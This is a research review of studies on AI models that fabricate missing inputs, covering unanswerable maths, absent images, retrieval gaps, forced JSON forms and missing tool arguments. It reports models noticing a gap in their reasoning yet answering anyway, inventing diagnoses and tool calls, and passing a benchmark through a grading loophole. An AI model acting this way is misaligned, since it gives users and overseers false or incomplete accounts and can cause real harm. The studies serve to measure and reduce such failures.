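Both reasoning models in this comparison learned by imitating written reasoning, so models can apparently pick up the habit without any further reinforcement learning. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on only 50 of DeepSeek R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. This was enough to make it abstain less often on school arithmetic with a missing number and give much longer responses.

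### When the model suspects a gap and answers anyway

Fan and colleagues built four sets of unanswerable mathematics problems. One has 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?". Another has 300 stories paired with the wrong question, such as a story about a boy eating cookies followed by a question about how many pencils "she" has. They made the other two sets by removing a necessary fact from 582 GSM8K problems and 58 harder MATH problems. The table shows how often each model identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

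| | Formulas | Wrong question | GSM8K, fact removed | MATH, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 98.3% | 44.0% | 15.4% |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 18.0% | 57.0% | 16.0% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 78.0% | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 76.0% | 93.0% | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 6.0% | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |

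The first two rows are the most informative because s1.1 is the Qwen model with reasoning training added. It did much worse than the original Qwen model on three of the four sets. But o1 did better than GPT-4o on all four, so a reasoning model doesn't have to be bad at this. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to explain the difference.

DeepSeek R1, when asked only "What is the value of a?", reasoned for several minutes and thousands of tokens, then answered 2. The reasoning models' responses to problems with a missing fact were usually two to four times as long as their responses to the complete versions. In most of the extra text, the models repeatedly reread the question and guessed what the user had meant.

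Fan and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check each reasoning step for doubts about whether the problem was solvable. On the GSM8K problems, DeepSeek R1 expressed such a doubt in 95.5% of its responses and s1.1 in all of them, usually within the first two or three steps. Yet each model abstained only about 16% of the time. Most of the remaining responses look like failures to report the problem, since the model had already expressed doubt in its reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally recognize unsolvable problems but don't abstain.

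However, doubts in the reasoning are imperfect evidence that a model has noticed that input is missing. Some reasoning models question almost everything, and s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they also wrongly counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions, particularly for s1.1.

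Work from 2026 mostly tries to fix the reward. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, agree that reinforcement learning can encourage models to invent missing information. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for correctly identifying what was missing. On unanswerable questions, the model became competitive with much larger ones, including DeepSeek R1, and it still did well on answerable questions.

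The reward needs careful design because a model can learn to abstain for the wrong reason. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that simple training on problems with missing premises made reasoning much shorter, which suggests that the model partly associated short responses with successful abstention. In the proposed remedy, the model first judges whether the problem is answerable. If it isn't, the model must stop there; otherwise, it must reason at some length before answering.

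But models can reason more briefly and still get better at abstaining. In a small study, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that people put no more effort into unanswerable tasks than into answerable ones, whereas reasoning models wrote more for the unanswerable ones. They then rewarded models with 4 and 8 billion weights for efficiently checking whether a task contained all the information needed. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models did no worse on answerable tasks.

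Training can also reward some ways of not answering more than others. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks asking for the missing fact first, then giving an answer that depends on it, then abstaining, and penalises unsupported assumptions. For the dog's prescription, a conditional answer would be 5 mg for every kilogram she weighs. A model can rarely give a conditional answer about a missing report, so the best response is usually to ask for the file.

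## Images and documents that never arrived

The simplest way to test whether a model asks for missing input is to send it a question about a picture without the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues did this in *Mirage* (2026) with the leading models of late 2025. Their test set, Phantom-0, contains 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from retinal photographs to floor plans. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question as plain text, with no other instructions and no indication that a picture was missing.

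The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the absent picture more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. The newest version of a model sometimes had a higher rate than its predecessors, which the researchers take as a sign that further training can make the problem worse.

The invented answers were often very specific. Asked about a number plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that it was from Texas. It also counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked which celestial object the picture showed, Gemini described Mars, GPT-4.1 described Saturn with its rings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon.

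To calculate the rates, the researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Responses that did neither counted as mirages, so a response that invented a picture but added "I can't be sure" was not counted. Text cases are hard to classify because a model can give a general answer without mentioning the missing input. Such answers are rare here because the questions are about what the picture shows, so almost any direct answer is a fabrication.

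Small changes in wording had large effects. When developers test models on images, they often add an instruction such as "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data". With this instruction, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat websites flagged the missing picture more often than the programming interfaces did, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed that advantage. Like "the attached report", the phrase implies that something has arrived.

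Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, several of them newer, on about 19,000 items. In three quarters of the items, the picture was either black or belonged to a different question. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 76% of these without expressing doubt, Kimi K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. (The published rates are 57.3%, 68.9% and 72.6%, because they are shares of all the items, including those with the right picture.)

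These rates are probably too high. The judge was given only the response, so an accurate description of the wrong picture counted as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares this kind of judge with human readers on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The mirage rate was 74% according to the judge and 39% according to the human readers.

Miah and colleagues also asked the models to both answer the question and classify each picture as related, unrelated or blank. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 15% of the unsuitable pictures, Kimi K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. This suggests these models can often detect the problem but don't report it unless the prompt raises the possibility. Llama 3.2, with 11 billion weights, still accepted 79%, which looks more like a failure to detect the problem.

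### What the invented pictures contain

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a scan and give a final diagnosis, telling it that one image was attached when none was. They sent this request 200 times, with different random seeds, for each of five image types: a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a tissue sample and a skin mole.

"Normal" and responses with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Some of the diseases named most often, including melanoma and a severe kind of heart attack, need urgent treatment.

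These runs show what the model assumes by default. If Gemini fills the gap with a plausible scan, each run is roughly one draw from P(e | x), the distribution over possible versions of the missing material, and 200 runs approximate that distribution. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* uses a similar formula for images and suggests why the distribution favours disease. Scans usually enter collections and publications because they show something noteworthy, so a model trained on them will give noteworthy scans a high probability.

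The wording of the request may also have contributed, since asking for a "final diagnosis" suggests there is something to diagnose. Asadi and colleagues didn't try a neutral request, such as asking whether the scan is normal. It is also unclear how often an unbiased model would diagnose disease, because people who ask about a scan are more likely to be ill than people in general. But even if it is statistically reasonable to assume the person is probably ill, doing so is dangerous because the user takes the answer as a finding about their own scan.

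### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the missing picture

A fabricated description can lead to the right answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six image and video benchmarks, with and without the pictures, and calculated

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

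The paper also reports how many questions three of the models answered correctly without pictures on three of the benchmarks. The table shows these counts as percentages. MMMU-Pro covers college subjects, MedXpertQA covers medicine, and MicroVQA covers microscopy.

| Accuracy without → with images | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% → 76.0% | 43.9% → 65.5% | 43.8% → 61.5% |
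| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% → 68.0% | 49.2% → 65.9% | 44.9% → 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% → 81.0% | 37.9% → 77.8% | 32.1% → 68.8% |

By these figures, the models kept between 47% and 75% of their accuracy without images, less than the headline average. Asadi and colleagues also write that every model's score without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro's results on MedXpertQA and MicroVQA contradict this, so the counts may come from a separate run.

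Part of any mirage score comes from lucky guesses. MedXpertQA has five options per question, so random guessing would get 20% right and give GPT-5.1 a mirage score of about 31%. The radiology questions in the study are all yes-or-no, so a model that gets 75% right with the picture would keep two thirds of that accuracy by guessing at random without it.

How much the picture matters varies widely between question sets. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports a similar test of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten sets. The table shows the five models' average results for six of those sets. The first two columns of figures don't add to 100% because some responses were empty, nearly all of them from GPT-5.5.

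| Question set | Answered without image | Flagged missing image | Correct without image | Correct with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 39% | 43% | 12% | 89% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 33% | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 48% | 36% | 31% | 67% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 75% | 13% | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 86% | 0% | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 80% | 3% | 41% | 43% |

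The models flagged the missing picture most often on the question sets where they needed it most. The format of the questions explains this pattern about as well as the more encouraging possibility that the models were judging whether they needed the picture. The last three sets are multiple choice, while the first two consist almost entirely of open questions. Among questions of the same format, how often the models answered without the picture was only weakly related to how much it would have helped, except on a small group of yes-or-no questions.

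Predictable questions also weaken training. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the answer, and let H be the average uncertainty about the answer. The best possible model that ignores pictures has a higher training loss than the best one that uses them, by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This difference is the information the picture adds once the question is known. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero, and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the picture. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing picture. In one of the same paper's experiments, further training only on matching pictures and questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45% to 96%.

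### When the prompt admits that the picture is missing

Asadi and colleagues compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 questions about images it had not been given. In "mirage mode", they told it to answer from the image as usual. In "guess mode", they told it that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess and explain its choice. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks in the paper's first table. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored higher in mirage mode in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in guess mode in only five, a difference too large to be chance.

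The researchers conclude that the model operates in at least two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the visible text, but when it treats the picture as present, it also exploits hidden patterns in how people write benchmark questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without pictures rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which gives some support to the idea that such patterns matter.

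There are simpler explanations, though. A model that knows the picture is gone may decline some questions, and a non-answer scores the same as a wrong one. The prompts required exactly one option, which would limit this but not rule it out. The word "guess" may also lead the model to reason less before it answers. The guess-mode prompt also contradicts itself, because it still tells the model to answer from the image. Counting the non-answers and measuring the length of the reasoning would help separate these possibilities, as would a prompt that states the picture is missing but asks for a careful answer instead of a guess.

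Another possibility lies between the two readings. When a model invents a picture, it writes down what such pictures usually show. This may help as a self-written example does, by putting knowledge from the weights into the text. The model would then work differently in the two conditions without having a special mode for mirages. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference, and the probes that Ben-Levi and colleagues trained don't settle the question.

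Whatever the cause, GPT-5.1 scored better when it was led to believe the missing input was present than when it was told the input was missing, so selecting prompts for accuracy alone would favour those that lead the model to invent input.

### A text model that beat radiologists

To test how well a model could do using hidden patterns, Asadi and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 language model with 3 billion weights, which cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it beat all the leading image models and outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

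The Qwen model probably learned which options tend to be correct in questions written this way, rather than memorising the test questions, because it came out about nine months before the benchmark. The radiologists hadn't practised on 100,000 similar questions, so the comparison is poor evidence of skill at reading X-rays. But it shows that a model can do very well on such a test, and explain its answers fluently, without seeing a picture.

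Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to make existing benchmarks more informative. Each model being compared first answers every question without pictures. The filter then removes any question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the rest with pictures. On MicroVQA, this left 240 of 1,042 questions. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1, from 63.5% to 22.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

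It is tempting to conclude that the other 802 questions were answerable from their text, but many of them were probably lucky guesses. If the three models' correct answers were completely unrelated to one another, the filter would keep a share of about

(1 − 0.438) × (1 − 0.449) × (1 − 0.321) = 0.21

and remove 79% of the questions. It actually removed 77%. If the text had given away a particular group of questions, the models should have been right on mostly the same ones, and the filter would have removed far fewer.

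*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* makes a similar criticism. The B-Clean rule flags 61% of the multiple-choice questions when applied to the paper's five models, and would flag about 70% if all five guessed at random. GPT-5.5 lowered the count by returning nothing for most questions asked without their pictures, but the rule clearly doesn't separate leaky questions from lucky guesses when there are only a few options. The rule flags 17.5% of open questions, which are more informative because guesses rarely succeed.

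The low scores on the remaining questions are close to the 20% that random choice among five options would give, partly because the filter by design keeps questions on which the models' expectations had led them to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures and recommend using them only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

### Diagnoses based on a description of the patient

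*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, investigated what the invented diagnoses depend on. Vohra asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole without attaching any image. The prompt either said nothing about the patient or began with one of 12 descriptions, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man," that combined two ages, two sexes and three racial labels. Vohra ran each prompt 100 times on each model, for a total of 11,700 calls.

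The models fabricated a diagnosis in 18% of calls, according to the university's account of the research, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026). The paper's figures imply that GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in nearly half of its calls, Claude in about 4% and Gemini in about 1% or less, so GPT-5.4 produced around nine tenths of the fabrications.

The tests behind Vohra's 18% rate and the 60% or more in Phantom-0 differ in ways that could account for much of the gap. Vohra's models had to fill in a form with a field for whether an image was present and a diagnosis field that they could leave empty. This made "no image" a standard answer, whereas in Phantom-0 the models had to raise the problem themselves. The scoring also differed, since Vohra counted only responses that named a diagnosis. The models were newer too. Vohra warns that the rates aren't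 comparable with those from earlier benchmarks, so the study can't show how much the models have improved.

The description of the patient strongly affected the diagnosis. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for 77% of the 32-year-old Black patients who asked about a chest X-ray. Claude refused to diagnose the mole when the prompt didn't describe the patient, but diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs for the 65-year-old white man. Vohra measured these shifts on a scale from 0, for identical distributions of answers, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Describing this man shifted Claude's answers by 0.83, while rewording the same request shifted them by at most 0.08.

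However, Claude refused in all 100 runs when the prompt said "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole". When Vohra made the same substitution for an older woman described as brown, GPT-5.4's answers hardly changed. It named seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, in 65% of runs with "lesion" and 62% with "mole". Testing only one of the two words would have given a misleading picture of Claude.

Melanoma really is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black adults in the United States. Vohra points out that the results could reflect either prejudice or a realistic estimate of who gets which disease. The direction of the shifts may be realistic, but 94% is too high. Sapio cites a cancer centre's estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes a melanoma. Even if people who ask about a mole are at much higher risk than average, a realistic estimate would rarely put melanoma first.

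Claude's responses for this patient also show that a model can acknowledge missing input in one part of a response and still fabricate in another. In 62 of the 94 responses with a diagnosis, the written reasoning acknowledged that there was no image, but the diagnosis field named a disease and the form recorded an image as present. A doctor reading the reasoning might notice the problem, but software that reads only the diagnosis field would not detect it.

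### Passages without the answer

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which finds documents related to a question and places passages from them in the model's context. The search may return passages on the right topic that lack the fact the user wants. The model then can't detect the gap just by checking whether the context is empty.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. The researchers checked that Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of a small sample, then had it apply this definition to three sets of questions. In Musique, whose questions each require several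 facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient.

Adding retrieved passages made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may increase a model's confidence. But these rates include questions whose passages contained the answer, where a model should stop abstaining, so they don't show how far abstention fell when the passages were insufficient.

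When the passages were insufficient, every model often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, though Claude abstained more than the others. The models still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. Some of the correct answers were yes-or-no guesses, and others combined the passages with what the model had learned in training. For example, one question is about the role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passages name the film's actresses but not the role, so the model has to recall it. The study checks only whether the answer is right, not whether the model attributes the role to the passages.

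*RefusalBench* tests more directly whether models recognise a faulty passage. It takes questions paired with adequate passages and damages them in 176 ways, grouped into six kinds. One kind removes a necessary fact. Some changes are mild enough that the model should still answer. The prompt lets the model either answer or give a code for the reason it can't, so unlike most users' prompts, it makes clear that the input may be faulty.

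With one document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, gave the right refusal code for only 73.0% of the questions it should have refused. With several documents, it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. These scores cover all six kinds of damage. A model that refused because of a "contradiction" when a fact was missing got no credit, so the failure rates overstate how often models answered when they should have refused. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably did better.

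### Is partial material worse than none?

Vohra's experiment has the cleanest comparison supporting this idea, although the partial material was a fact about the patient rather than part of the image. GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis for 11% of the chest X-rays and 19% of the moles without a description of the patient, and for about half of each with one. The one-sentence description made some diagnoses much more plausible than others, but it contained no information about what the image showed. Claude still refused every time in 30 of the 36 combinations of patient and image type.

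The comparison of black and wrong pictures in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests the opposite. Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 74% of black pictures, 38% of wrong pictures of the right type and 24% of pictures from another field. An unrelated photograph gives the model something else to describe, which can make the mismatch obvious. The comparison doesn't include prompts with no picture, so it can't show whether a black picture causes more mirages than no picture.

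Partial material therefore seems to encourage fabrication when it makes a particular answer look likely, and to discourage it when it visibly conflicts with the question. Retrieved passages usually make an answer look likely, because the search selects them for their similarity to the question. Documents that arrive incomplete usually do too. For example, a manual missing its pressure limit still names the right machine and explains how to operate it, and a model trained on hundreds of similar manuals can estimate a typical limit.

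## Required fields and tool calls that leave no room for "missing"

In Vohra's study of missing scans, the models filled in a form and could leave the diagnosis blank. Many forms that developers give models don't allow this. Suppose a company has a model sort customer calls using a form with a required "customer_sentiment" field, whose options are "satisfied", "neutral" and "frustrated". The field presupposes that the customer expressed some feeling and that the model has a record of it. If the recording never reached the model, every permitted answer is a guess. The form repeats this presupposition for every call the company processes, whereas a user who mentions an attachment makes a similar one only once.

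### How software enforces a form

Developers usually describe such a form with a JSON schema. JSON is a common text format for exchanging data between programs, made up of names and values. The schema lists the fields, marks the required ones and sets what each can hold, such as any text or only values from a fixed list.

If a developer merely asks for this format in the prompt, the model can still reply in ordinary prose. Constrained decoding makes that impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the software works out, after every token, which tokens the schema allows next, and lowers the probability of all the others to zero. If V is the set of allowed tokens, the probability of an allowed token w becomes

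P′(w) = P(w) / Σᵥ P(v), summing over every v in V

Suppose a model reaches the sentiment field without a transcript. It gives a probability of 0.94 to tokens that would begin a note about the missing transcript, 0.03 to "frustrated", 0.02 to "neutral" and 0.01 to "satisfied". The schema rules out the note, so the probabilities of the other three rise to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Half the time the form will record a frustrated customer, and nothing in it will show that the model originally gave this answer a probability of 0.03.

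Under OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, developers must mark every field as required, and the model returns a value for each one. Developers can make a field optional in practice by letting it accept "null", meaning no value. The interface also has a separate channel for refusals, but it is for requests that the model declines on safety grounds. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) cites a finding by Iwanowski and Gahbler that forcing structured output when a model locates objects in an image can also produce fake objects that fit the format.

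### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much the format matters by asking 13 models, in three different ways, how people had reacted to a social media post. The 40 synthetic posts included counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply.

In one format, the model answered in a few sentences of prose. In another, it filled in a JSON form where it could choose "insufficient evidence" in fields with a fixed list of values and leave the other fields null. The last format was a form that allowed neither and required a sentiment, several themes from the replies and a representative quote. A program counted a completed form as fabricated if it gave concrete values for the sentiment, themes and quote, and another model judged the prose.

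| Share of trials with fabrication | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Six other open models | 92–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

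GPT-5.5 described the missing replies in one of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it filled in a form with no "insufficient evidence" option. It reported, for example, that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes. With only 40 trials the exact rates are uncertain, but chance can't explain a difference this large. Ten of the 13 models described the missing replies in every trial with that form.

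Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. This is convincing for GPT-5.5, which answered honestly whenever it could, but less so for most of the open models, which already fabricated in nearly every trial in prose, so their rates could hardly rise. GPT-5.5's fabrication rate rose by 98 points. The next largest rise was 35 points, in the smaller Gemma model, and Haiku's rate fell.

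The open models mostly ignored the "insufficient evidence" option, and six of the nine fabricated every time. Usman writes in the abstract that all nine ignored it, but the larger Gemma model avoided fabricating in 40% of trials when the form offered the option, compared with 12% in prose.

A further test used constrained decoding on five of the open models, with "insufficient evidence" or null still available. All five fabricated in every trial. In about 200 trials, they never used the option for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but two of the models used it a total of 12 times for a field about how controversial the post was. Usman takes this to show that the models notice the option and avoid it where it would leave them without an answer. Another possible explanation is that they have a stronger default guess for sentiment than for controversy.

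### Breaking the form instead of filling it

The three Claude models handled the restrictive form differently. In all 40 of its trials, Haiku explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Sonnet fabricated in 90% of its trials. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in about seven.

Usman takes this as evidence that resistance comes from training, not size. That may be right, but the models differ in both release and size tier, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training and size. It does show that the more capable models in a family don't always fabricate less.

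Haiku's 0% also needs careful reading, because the scoring counts a broken form as not fabricated. Its answers were truthful, but most software would reject the text as an error. Usman calls this the refusal tax. GPT-5.5 with the "insufficient evidence" option was the only combination that never fabricated or broke the format.

Haiku could write its explanation only because the prompt requested the form without enforcing it. Constrained decoding would have blocked the explanation, and the experiment doesn't show what Haiku would have written instead. GPT-5.5 could also have replied in prose, but it filled in the form.

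### The customer whose call had no transcript

Usman also gave GPT-5.5 and the Claude models 20 synthetic support tickets. Each included details such as its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but a note that the call audio was "not transcribed" replaced the customer's words.

GPT-5.5 behaved as before. It fabricated in all 20 trials when the format had no "insufficient evidence" option, and in none when it had that option or answered in prose. The Claude models never fabricated in any format. Even Sonnet, which had invented a crowd's reactions in 90% of trials, refused every time to invent a customer's reactions. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program could read. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals weren't due to general caution.

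Usman suggests that the contrast may arise because safety training treats inventing one person's words as more harmful than summarising a crowd. He concedes, though, that the ticket form required a verbatim quote, which makes the invention more obvious. The tickets also included a notice that the transcript was missing, whereas the posts just came without replies, so the model had to detect the gap itself.

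On the form without the option, GPT-5.5 picked a sentiment for all 20 tickets, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority customer who had already been in touch three times. It invented complaints in three tickets but no quotes, writing "no quote available" in that field. The claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 invented customer quotes is therefore wrong. The model evidently detected the gap, since it reported it in the quote field, but the closed list of sentiments had no room for a disclaimer, so the invented sentiment is a reporting failure. This pattern comes from only one model and 20 tickets, though, and on the social posts the open models also filled text fields with invented quotes.

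Whether "frustrated" is an invention is debatable. Three earlier contacts are some evidence of frustration, just as 12,400 likes are some evidence of approval, so the fields aren't quite as unanswerable as they were meant to be. But anyone who reads the finished record will take "frustrated" as a description of the call, and nothing in the form shows that the model inferred it from the ticket's history.

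Other weaknesses affect some results more than others. Usman worked alone and used English inputs generated from templates. The model that judged the prose agreed with a second judge 93% of the time, but the agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect). The scores for the forms don't depend on that judge. GPT-5.5 and the Claude models ran inside their developers' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman expects that any such instructions made the effect look smaller, but instructions to follow formats closely would have made it look larger.

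A final test, with only ten trials per model, added an instruction not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. On the form without an "insufficient evidence" option, GPT-5.5 and three of the open models still fabricated every time. The instruction worked completely for Phi-4, which left every field null even though the form didn't allow nulls.

### Arguments the user never gave

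A model also fills in fields when it calls a tool. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as a weather service, with a schema for the details each one needs. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value, called an argument, for each detail. Software then runs the tool and adds the result to the context.

If the user leaves out a required detail, the model should ask for it. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and Claude may fill in "New York, NY". Anthropic says its Opus models are much more likely to ask, while Sonnet models may ask or infer a value.

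Enforcing the schema doesn't prevent a model from inventing a value. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends strict enforcement when a model adds parameters that the schema doesn't contain, but an invented location such as "New York, NY" still satisfies the schema. Developers can also force the model to call a tool. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the model then writes no text before the call, even if the prompt asks for some, so it can't ask the user for the location first.

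An invented tool-call argument can do more damage than an invented sentence, because the software acts on it. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wanted to add a company to a stock watchlist but didn't say which one. The model assumed Apple and added it. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the model added that too, but left Apple on the list.

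*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models ask for missing information. The conversations come from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a widely used test of tool use. In 200 of them, the user leaves out a detail that a tool requires, and the model should ask for it. In another 200, the tool is missing, and the model should tell the user it can't do the task. The user or the software supplies the missing piece in the next turn.

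The table shows how often each model gave the right kind of response at any point in the conversation, and how often it passed the benchmark's own grading.

| | Asked for missing detail | Passed | Reported missing tool | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 63.0% |
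| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 74.5% | 17.0% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.4 asked for missing details less than half as often as GPT-5, but reported missing tools more often. Their pass rates on missing details were almost the same, so the benchmark's score does not reflect this difference in asking.

xLAM-2-70b, a model trained specifically for calling tools, hardly ever asked but had the best pass rates of all the models tested. It must have passed at least 66% of the missing-detail conversations without asking a single question. The grading explains how. It compares the state of a simulated system with the correct state after each turn, but skips turns in which the correct response is to take no action. These include the turn in which the model should have asked. A model can therefore submit a placeholder such as "my_token" as a login token, receive the real one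 a turn later, and pass.

A model that doesn't ask hasn't always invented something, and the researchers identified questions and refusals by looking for typical phrases, which can miss some. How often models ask also depends on the setting. On a separate test with simulated airline and retail customers, GPT-5.4 and xLAM-2-8b both asked a question in all 36 conversations that called for one, although xLAM-2-8b had asked in only 19.5% of the BFCL conversations. This is a weak test because models ask about many things in a long customer-service conversation and any question counts.

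### Calls to tools that don't exist

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 78 conversations in which xLAM-2-8b never reported that a tool was missing. In 92.3% of them, it called the tool that the researchers had withheld. In one, a user wanted to buy 150 Tesla shares, but the model had no tool for placing orders. It called the order tool anyway, with the correct name and arguments. When the tool became available in the next turn, the model placed the order again, leaving a duplicate.

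Qwen3-8B made an error that was harder to notice. It had no tool for refuelling, and when asked to fill a car's tank and start the engine, it started the engine and never mentioned the fuel. Like a general answer to a question about a missing report, this response didn't tell the user that anything was missing.

A model can name absent tools that it learned about in training. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, when given no tools, still tries to call tools that it apparently used in training. The model also mentioned more than 170 different tools for browsing code in its text, most of them in under 2% of samples, and the researchers consider these rare ones inventions. They distinguish tools used in training from invented ones by checking whether the model calls a tool as well as describing it.

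*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond when a tool is missing, using a prompt much like the null-shot phrase. Each of 296 requests told the model to use a named tool, but the context contained no tools. When asked to use "get_restaurant_address" for the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it had used the tool and found the address, "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Unlike the null-shot experiment, this test measures fabrication from the responses. A second set of 296 requests came with an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

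The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary model, and the second is for a version trained to reason or run with reasoning switched on.

| Share of responses judged as hallucination | No tools | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
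| Kimi K2 | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

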